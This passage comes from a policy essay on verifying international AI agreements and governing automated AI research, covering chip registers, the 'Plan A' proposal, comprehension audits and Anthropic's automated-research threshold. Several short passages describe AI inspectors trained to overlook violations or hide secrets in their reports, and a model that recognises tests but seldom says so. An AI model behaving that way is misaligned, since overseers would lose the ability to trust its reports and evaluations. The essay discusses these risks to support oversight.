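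Limits on connections would weaken first, because these methods need so little traffic. Registers of chips would hold up better, since splitting a cluster among ten sites doesn't reduce the number of chips that someone has to account for.

### New chips and fewer people

Verification equipment has to match the hardware it monitors. Auditors can't infer a data centre's work from its power use unless they know how much power each job takes on that chip, and network taps have to keep up with the connections they monitor. Every new generation of chips would require new measurements and perhaps new devices. If AI shortened chip design time, new generations might arrive faster than auditors could approve equipment for them, though the need to manufacture each new design would limit this.

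New chips are also an opportunity, because manufacturers can build verification into them. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and every new chip has the required features. After three years, the older chips would provide only an eighth of total capacity. But there would be as many of them as before, and an eightfold efficiency gain over those three years would make them eight times as useful for a forbidden run. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to keep track of old chips, or destroy them, long after the chips stopped mattering commercially.

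Automation would also weaken the verification layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues warn that developing AI may require fewer people as AI systems take over the engineering, though somebody would still have to run the organisation and maintain the machines. Inspectors or informers could expose a secret project with 32,000 chips and hundreds of engineers. A project with 320 chips and automated researchers could be harder to detect, because it might need only a few trusted people and a room that nobody has reason to visit.

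### What better algorithms leave unchanged

The best reply is that counting chips doesn't depend on algorithms. A register that accounts for 99% of the world's AI chips still accounts for 99% after a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Better software also doesn't create more chips, and the hardware loops that would produce them take years.

Large-scale automated research also needs a lot of compute. A secret project with a thousandth of a frontier developer's chips could run only a thousandth as many automated researchers, and any improvement that helped it would also help the declared projects. It might reproduce a capability that others already had, but would struggle to get ahead of them.

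This is a good argument, but Chan and colleagues estimate millions of AI researchers, and a thousandth of that is still thousands, about as many as frontier companies employ today. Whether a small hidden cluster could support a serious research organisation would depend on how large its experiments had to be, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. Parties that want to stop any single rival from racing ahead can tolerate a few hundred missing chips, as long as the declared sector has far more. But those chips may be enough to defeat an agreement meant to ensure that nobody ever builds a particular dangerous model. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent a fixed capability indefinitely. They think it could be used to monitor the newest capabilities, so that governments can prepare defences before others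 obtain them. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production, and perhaps also compute-heavy algorithmic experiments, but Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that an AI agreement would be harder to verify than earlier arms control because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", they use general-purpose inputs, and whoever secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. The comparison with silos seems too pessimistic for today's largest runs, which need huge buildings and power supplies, but it fits a cluster of 320 chips well.

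Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. No system can yet verify that, so the statement doesn't commit the company to anything for now. Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was ahead. A company in a race has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound if its rivals are close behind.

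The company cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify limits on complex technology. It added that the equipment and trust for such arrangements took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

### How "Plan A" would verify limits

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. In the scenario it recommends, the United States and China agree to control the pace of AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

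In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the rules would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register with their government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government stop them at any time, and the parties would use cruder switches until that software was ready.

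The plan combines several of the layers above. For instance, to ensure that a data centre runs only existing models, its operators would remove the fast network between racks, record the remaining traffic and rerun a sample of the work on separate machines.

Verification built into chips would have to cover nearly all of the world's AI compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the target at about 99%. If there were 10 million chips like those in the example, the uncovered 1% would be 100,000, enough for three of the original 10^26 FLOP runs at once, or about 300 after a hundredfold efficiency gain. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that covert projects would fall behind the declared ones. He is probably right as long as efficiency improves slowly and the declared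 projects keep adding chips.

Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress so that most of the improvement in AI comes from compute, which inspectors can count. But it would also require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that none of them gains a secret advantage, and a covert project could read that research too. One commenter on the announcement objected that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share for the years up to 2023.

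The same uncertainty applies to phones and laptops. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to take over secretly. After a hundredfold efficiency gain, it would take 0.05 to 0.1%, if such weak and scattered devices could benefit fully from the gain. The plan does address growth in consumer hardware. If production were on course to roughly double, governments would limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI.

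Friedman objects that the plan is less "trustless" than its supporters think, because each side would still have to trust the other's declarations, the inspectors, the monitoring devices and whoever settles disputes. He also points to the project's own assessment, which rates core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short unsigned summary, says the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. That is much less than the estimates for on-chip features, although devices added to existing chips should be quicker to develop. The summary also says the plan assumes it would take ten years before anybody could assemble enough compute that inspectors can't track. Faster algorithmic progress would threaten that assumption.

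According to Astral Codex Ten, even in the scenario, governments ignore the idea until 2028 or 2029. If they began work on verification only then, and it took one to two years, they would have it between 2029 and 2031. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody intervenes. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government start earlier and use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

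## Whether AI could speed up governance as much as AI development

Verification equipment is of little use until governments agree on what to verify, which also takes time. But if AI can do the work of researchers, it may also be able to do some of the work of officials, diplomats and inspectors. If it sped up their work as much as it sped up AI development, rules could keep pace with the technology however fast it changed.

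Making and applying a rule takes roughly seven steps. Officials notice a change, analyse it and draft a response. They negotiate with the people whose consent they need, and a legislature or head of government ratifies the result. Inspectors then check who is complying, and regulators or courts enforce the rule against anyone who isn't.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt think AI could help with most of this. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they argue that people can get useful tools sooner by collecting training data, writing tests of how well the tools forecast or negotiate, and preparing institutions to adopt them. For some tools this might save only weeks or months, but during rapid progress that could be enough to have a defence ready before the danger arrives. Anyone can start this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability usually requires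 many developers to agree.

### Noticing, analysing and drafting

AI forecasting tools could warn officials earlier, and AI agents can already read more papers and company filings than any government office. Getting officials to agree that a change is serious may be harder. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought point out that if each advance is modest, there may never be an obvious moment to react. They suggest choosing that moment in advance, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers.

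Officials would still need data from the companies to know when that point had come. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that companies commonly send regulators inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. AI could help an agency find inconsistencies in the data it receives, but it can't analyse data that a company doesn't share.

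AI could save the most time in analysis and drafting. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) suggests that AI systems could draft many more versions of a rule than human staff could. Companies' AI systems would write detailed comments on each version, and the regulator's systems would compile and analyse the comments. Companies could also ask how a rule applies to them and get an answer almost at once.

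But some delays are written into law. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may have been partly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Notice periods give people outside government a chance to find out about a decision and object to it. If AI helps those people read and respond faster, shorter periods become easier to justify, but a legislature or agency would still have to change the rules.

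### What would remain of a 24-month process

Suppose a government takes 24 months to get from the first warning to an enforceable rule, and analysis and drafting account for 30% of that, or 7.2 months. If AI makes both instant, the other steps still take 16.8 months. By Amdahl's law, the whole process is only about 1.4 times as fast (24 / 16.8).

At the old pace of research, developers would have made two years of progress during the 24 months. If research is now twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, they make 2.8 years of progress in 16.8 months, so the government has lost ground despite becoming faster. The table shows what happens if AI removes a larger share of the work.

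| Share of the process that becomes instant | Months left | Speed-up | AI progress meanwhile, if research is twice as fast | If research is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 years | 14 years |
| 60% | 9.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 2.4 | 10 | 5 months | 2 years |

If the pace of AI development doubled, the government would have to finish in 12 months to keep up. It would need to save another 4.8 months on the steps that depend on people, which seems achievable. If the pace increased tenfold, the government would have to finish in 2.4 months, which is shorter than the standard period for objecting to a change in the EU's compute threshold.

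The 30% is an assumption, and the true share varies. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report that found American agencies took an average of 1,675 days, more than four and a half years, to complete an environmental impact statement. AI could save far more than 30% of that time if most of it goes on analysis and writing, but would save less if agencies spend most of it waiting for field surveys, public comments and decisions.

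### When companies can automate compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier focus mainly on the companies that have to follow the rules. They expect AI agents to run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators, which they call automated compliance. Automated compliance would make rules cheaper to follow, which weakens a common argument for regulating later.

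The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they propose what they call an automatability trigger. A legislature would pass a law now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Their example is a ban on the unauthorised export of the weights of a model that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing for that ability currently takes human experts, whom a small company might not be able to afford. The ban would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that wrongly flagged or wrongly cleared no more than 1% of models and cost at most $10,000 per model.

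Lawmakers could complete the slow political steps early, with the rule taking effect once AI progress makes an automated test possible. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous model could arrive before the test does. Somebody could also misuse the test by training a model to score as highly as possible on it.

They also list work that AI can't speed up much, such as guarding a data centre or running tests that require human testers. AI also can't shorten fixed periods, such as a six-month wait that a law might impose before developers distribute the weights of their most advanced models. The purpose of such a wait is to give everyone else time to prepare.

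Early results show that software can make audits much faster, but people still have to review what it flags. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes software that checks AI systems against parts of the EU's AI Act. A manual audit of one chatbot had taken 72 hours. With the software, reaching the same findings took 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged. Even if the software had taken no time, that review would have limited the speedup to about five times. The software also doesn't cover a company's organisational duties.

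*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) finds a similar limit in nuclear licensing, where a regulator sends an applicant requests for more information. It estimates that AI agents would need about $400 of computing for one of the most novel requests, but that people would still do $27,000 worth of work on it, or 108 hours at the study's rate of $250 an hour. Even if both organisations use AI agents internally, their messages still have to go through people. Letting the agents communicate directly would remove the delay this causes, if both sides were willing to rely on what the agents agreed.

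Enforcement would probably speed up least. AI can assemble evidence and draft a complaint, but the accused company has a right to respond and usually to appeal. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest reducing the number of disputes instead. A company that properly used an approved compliance system could face fewer inspections, or courts could presume it had complied unless someone proved otherwise.

### Human review and comprehension audits

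If people have to review what AI systems produce, the amount of review may grow with the pace of research. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that making AI development 30 times as fast could require at least 30 times as many hours of human oversight. A project with 100 full-time reviewers would then need at least 3,000. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends a hard limit on how much a developer lets its internal models speed up research. The 30-fold figure is illustrative and assumes that each piece of research needs as much human attention as before.

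In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that ten thousand AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read roughly 100 million words a day, or about a ten-thousandth of the output. This ratio overstates the problem, since managers have never read every note their staff make, but people would depend on AI-written summaries for nearly everything they knew about the research. Lermen also expects them to check less carefully after the first few rounds turn out well.

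In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, proposed checking whether anybody at the company still understands the work. An audit would go as follows:

1. Independent auditors with access to the company's internal work choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models.
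2. They study it, then question the people responsible for perhaps 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people can use AI to find and display documents but not to produce answers.
3. For every important aspect, at least one person has to show that they understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field as a whole can.
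4. If the team fails, the company stops developing the work and pauses any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If teams don't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project (1 − 0.75^17). If the share is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how much research the company does, so the auditors' workload would not have to grow thirtyfold along with the research.

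However, finding one failure doesn't reveal where the others are, and the auditors need time to learn how the company works. Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 audits as a modest quarterly budget. At ten times the old pace, each quarter would bring what used to be two and a half years of progress. The teams would also have to work slowly enough to understand what they approve. That requirement makes the audits a safeguard, but it also gives a company in a close race a reason to refuse them.

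Something like this seems to be needed. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and when they analysed leading open-source AI projects, they found that people now write fewer review comments per line of code. They know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes development conditional on human understanding. The audits would require meaningful internal access, which OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded auditors.

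### Negotiating and ratifying

AI could help negotiators find terms they would otherwise miss. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine tools that explore a large range of possible agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of each. Such tools could also use information that each side keeps secret from the other. Suppose one government would accept up to 12 inspections a year and its rival would settle for as few as eight, but neither admits this for fear of getting worse terms. An AI mediator given both figures in confidence could propose ten.

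Each government would still have a reason to give the mediator a false figure, and each would want proof that the mediator wasn't secretly working for the other. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that better tools for making commitments could help someone extort opponents with credible threats. Humanity might also use these tools to lock in a choice before being wise enough to make it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic about AI advice, but they think even superintelligence might not greatly shorten the years it takes to negotiate a treaty or create an institution. Leaders have to understand an agreement before they sign it, and some may ignore good advice because they dislike it or don't trust its source. Politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty. Ratification also depends on who holds office, and terms of office normally last years.

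A faster race could also shorten the time in which an agreement is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a deal in which the United States and China promise that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While neither knows who will win, each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has clearly won, it no longer has a selfish reason to sign. If automated research settles the race in months, negotiations that take years will finish too late.

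### What took time in the 2026 US–China talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for three days in Washington in September 2026. Their governments then announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

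Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, nearly eight weeks later. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they discussed superintelligence with great interest but without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The two leaders also wanted different things from the talks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

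The most specific result came out the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Eight days later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

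The governments lacked a common aim and a procedure for carrying out what they had agreed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they were short of analysis or drafts. An AI system could have written twenty definitions of superintelligence in a minute, but the leaders would still have had to choose one, knowing that some definitions would restrict their own country's projects more than their rival's. Nine weeks passed between the Washington announcement and Udinmwen's article. At ten times the old pace, research would make roughly 21 months of progress in that time.

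The talks may save time later, because once an incident channel works, either government can use it within minutes without arranging another summit. But people have to set up the channel before AI can speed it up.

### Inspectors that rivals could both trust

Governments hesitate to let inspectors in partly because a human inspector who has seen a rival's training methods can't forget them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI systems could inspect without leaking what they see. An AI inspector could examine a developer's code and records inside a sealed facility and report only whether the developer had broken the agreed rule. The host could then delete the AI. An AI inspector could also read every record, while a human team would have to rely on samples.

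Both governments would first have to check the AI inspector itself, because whoever trained it might have taught it to overlook one side's violations or to hide secrets in the wording of its reports. Restricting it to a yes or no would leave very little room for secrets but wouldn't prevent a false answer. Each side could run its own inspector on the same records and treat any disagreement as grounds for a human visit, though each would still have to let the other's software into the facility.

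Testing the inspector might not show whether it is reliable, because an inspector that could tell a test from a real inspection might behave well only in the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of recognising a test in 29% of transcripts but mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen adds that building a reliable AI overseer is itself an aim of alignment research, so governments can't count on having one in time to supervise that research.

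Rivals have built shared inspection tools before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions, so each could check the other's compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting them. But governments don't have to wait for trusted AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Granting that access is a political decision that better software can do little to speed up.

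### Why developers would probably stay ahead

Developers can use their best models before governments can, and this head start grows if governments are slow to adopt even the public ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a ministry takes another year to approve it. The ministry's new system would then be 16 months behind the developer's. If research were moving at ten times its old pace, that gap would equal more than 13 years of progress at the old pace.

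An older model is good enough for sorting public comments or checking whether a report is complete, but much less useful for checking the claims of a company whose own AI is far better. Governments could reduce the gap in capability by waiving some procurement rules, negotiating confidentiality agreements with developers and training staff now, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend.

AI research also has clearer measures of success than policy does. Lermen argues that automation will speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, where researchers don't agree on how to score success. The argument seems at least as strong for policy, because people who disagree about a law's purpose will also disagree about whether it worked.

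Some of the delay in government adoption of AI protects the public. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all the work of entire departments, their design would matter as much as the choice of a department head, so Congress should have to approve them. Automating government would then require a political step that developers don't face when they use a new model in their own research.

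### How much crises and prior authority could save

Some political steps can be fast, even without modern AI. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, critical information had been taking nine and a half hours to reach the White House, and within a year it took less than an hour. That made this one step roughly ten times faster.

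Governments can also prepare their decisions in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a US government project to build advanced AI, in which both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. Officials would keep detailed plans for crises such as the theft of a model. If the project paused because its own AI had become too dangerous, the plan would be to tell China, ideally with evidence it could verify, and propose a treaty. A shared danger might make China more willing to listen. Baker and colleagues point to the history of arms control as evidence that extreme risks can lead even rivals to cooperate.

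This reply is good where one government can act alone, but weaker where two governments have to agree, because a crisis gives them a reason to hurry but no quick way to check each other's claims. Haste can also make decisions worse. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, thought that if the group had had only 24 hours to decide, it would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks". A crisis also can't speed up a response until people notice it, and the public may not see what happens inside an AI company until it is too late to prevent harm.

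Powers agreed in advance avoid some of this haste, because officials can think about a decision before they have to make it. They work best if a legislature has granted them by law. A leader acting alone can make a rule quickly, but the next leader can revoke it just as quickly, as happened to Executive Order 14110 after 15 months. But in the example above, a legislature that waited until research had accelerated would need 16.8 months to pass such a law, even with instant analysis and drafting.

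## How rules could be written for a sudden change of pace

A legislature could avoid starting too late by passing a law now whose duties begin only once AI research reaches a stated pace or degree of automation. O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger is similar, except that its duties begin when compliance becomes cheap. A trigger tied to the pace of research should go out of date less easily than a FLOP count, because it responds to the change that makes FLOP counts outdated. But someone has to measure that change, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

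### Indicators of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes ways to track how much of AI research is done by AI, how fast AI is improving and whether people still oversee the work. It defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because AI systems produce more work to check while researchers lose the hands-on knowledge needed to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them more closely than human staff would tolerate.

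Benchmarks don't capture much of this, since most test software engineering and not, for example, who decides which experiments to run. The table lists some proposed indicators and other reasons each might change.

| Indicator | What a change could mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computing, instead of staff | AI is replacing researchers | The company is running larger experiments |
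| Number of researchers | Fewer people understand the work | Ordinary layoffs |
| How researchers spend their time | They have moved from doing research to checking it | A project has reached a different stage |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People have given up some control | The company has changed what it counts as high-stakes |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process | Control over them is weakening | Better monitoring finds more incidents |

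No indicator is reliable alone, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues would interpret them together. For instance, they would be concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-produced research also increased.

One proposal is for governments to collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a change at the company that matters most. If one of five developers became six times as fast and the others didn't change, the average pace would only double.

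In the September paper, Chan and colleagues go further. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate the returns to research effort, so the reports would also help determine whether an explosion is likely. Governments could also place independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

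A reporting duty is easier to agree on than a trigger. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured transparency, but they were split over whether governments should set "red lines" that developers must not cross. The interviews preceded most of the acceleration that METR measured, so opinions may have changed. Still, unlike a trigger, a reporting duty can begin without agreement on where the line should be.

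Companies would also have a reason to manipulate any indicator with legal consequences. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. If new duties began at 30%, a company could stay below the line by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Records of how researchers spend their time might expose this, because the approvals would take only seconds, but an auditor who could interview the employee would be more likely to detect it.

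### Anthropic's own trigger

Anthropic has already tried a trigger of this kind on itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and one of its thresholds concerns automated research. The company considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
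- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second case has a more exact test. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

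Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. If that pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it normally grows in two. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be nearly enough to double the pace.

The February version of the policy was less clear. It referred to compressing two years of progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one, which some readers thought could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. Had it applied, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 would have put the company over the policy's threshold by the second quarter of 2026.

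Measuring the pace proved harder than defining it. In February, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. In its risk report that month, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

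According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic reported in August that it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but it thought those models might already have met the threshold, since one leading indicator was at 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR would have preferred the public report to say "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

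No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and the threshold was well inside the confidence interval of METR's later estimate. Whoever was authorized to interpret the evidence could therefore reasonably have decided either way.

The company's position then changed within about a week. In early November, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra compared the findings with the policy's two-part test and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already met the threshold.

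*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November, Anthropic said in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

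The difference could still matter. The policy requires a full outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, it is unclear whether the review is required.

### Who measures and who decides

Anthropic wrote the definition, collected most of the data and decided when it had met the threshold. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. Anthropic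 can also change the policy, and has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

The company has a strong interest in the answer. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Even so, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, before any outside body could make it do so. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, but nobody has a comparable legal claim against a company that misjudges its own voluntary threshold.

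Outside reviewers have gained some independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could veto its publication, though it didn't remove anything. In the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. But METR can only publish an opinion. If a law used the same threshold, it would need to give an outside body access to the data and the authority to declare that the threshold had been crossed.

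Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and public risk reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand attacks by the best-resourced states, but doesn't promise to meet them alone. It would delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. In a close race, crossing the threshold would therefore increase monitoring and disclosure without slowing development.

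### Conditional pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter left open what pacing would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, turn it into a conditional rule:

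1. Officials specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them after careful analysis.
2. If a company exceeds a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work.
3. The company can use them to spread existing AI more widely, for example by serving more customers or building new applications. It can also use them to make further automation safer or society more resilient.

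Fist and colleagues expect that AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today. They want to avoid weekly or daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how far capabilities can rise in a given period, but they leave the numbers for later. The leading models have recently gained about two points a month on Epoch AI's index. A cap of, for example, 12 points a quarter would allow twice that pace. A developer improving at ten times the recent pace would reach the cap in 18 days and have more than ten weeks left in the quarter for other work.

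The company would also have reasons to cheat. It could keep its most capable model off the benchmark, or describe ordinary capabilities research as safety work. Some projects really are both, since a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful. Inspectors would need to see what the company was running on its chips as well as its benchmark scores.

A rule that slows AI research could delay cures and economic growth, which is a serious drawback. The drawback is larger when research makes up more of the wait. In the earlier medical example, two years of research preceded 13 years of product development and adoption. Patients would wait 13.2 years in total if research ran at ten times the old pace, and 14 years if a rule held it to twice the old pace, a delay of about ten months. If the redirected staff and computing shortened the later stages by just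 over 6%, patients would wait no longer than they would without the rule. But ten months can be too long for someone who is already ill, and the delay would be a larger share of the wait for products that people adopt quickly.

A false alarm would impose these burdens without improving safety. When the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, a trigger based only on pace would nearly have fired, although AI was doing little of the research. Anthropic guards against this by requiring that automation plausibly be responsible for the faster progress, but identifying the cause of progress is harder than measuring it. The data can also conflict. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend from its Mythos models onwards, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

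Waiting for certainty is also risky. If officials needed six months of scores to confirm a tenfold acceleration, developers would make as much progress as they used to make in five years before any duty took effect.

A sensible compromise is to let weak evidence trigger light duties and require strong evidence for heavier ones. For instance, a company might have to report monthly and admit auditors after a measured speed-up of 1.5, while limits on research would need confirmation from an outside body. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements might make sense.

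Fist and colleagues similarly favour steps governments should take now that would be useful even if automated research never became dangerous, such as protecting whistleblowers and giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. They accept that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. But they worry that an unprepared government could respond to public anger with badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

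### Powers agreed in advance

Incentives may not be enough if research becomes dangerous within weeks. Chan and colleagues argue that governments need to prepare stronger measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges. A company might have to monitor its automated research adequately before expanding it, or run its riskiest systems on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also agree procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research jobs. This would be much quicker than passing a law, and more precise than cutting off a building's electricity, which would also stop hospitals and businesses from using the models running there. These procedures would work less well where the developer owns the data centre.

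A government could also use the same powers to favour one company, an abuse that Chan and colleagues warn about. An official free to interpret a speed-up of "about two" could decide that a rival had crossed the threshold and the favoured company hadn't. Fist and colleagues judge near-term policies partly by their risk of misuse, and also want to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

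A law could reduce the danger by applying one published test to every company and having an outside body do the measuring. It could also make emergency orders expire unless a court or legislature extended them. If research were moving ten times as fast as before, even a 30-day order would hold back what used to be about ten months of progress. But reviewers would need to see the evidence within those 30 days, and the company would probably regard much of it as secret.

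### Regulating the company, or banning the practice

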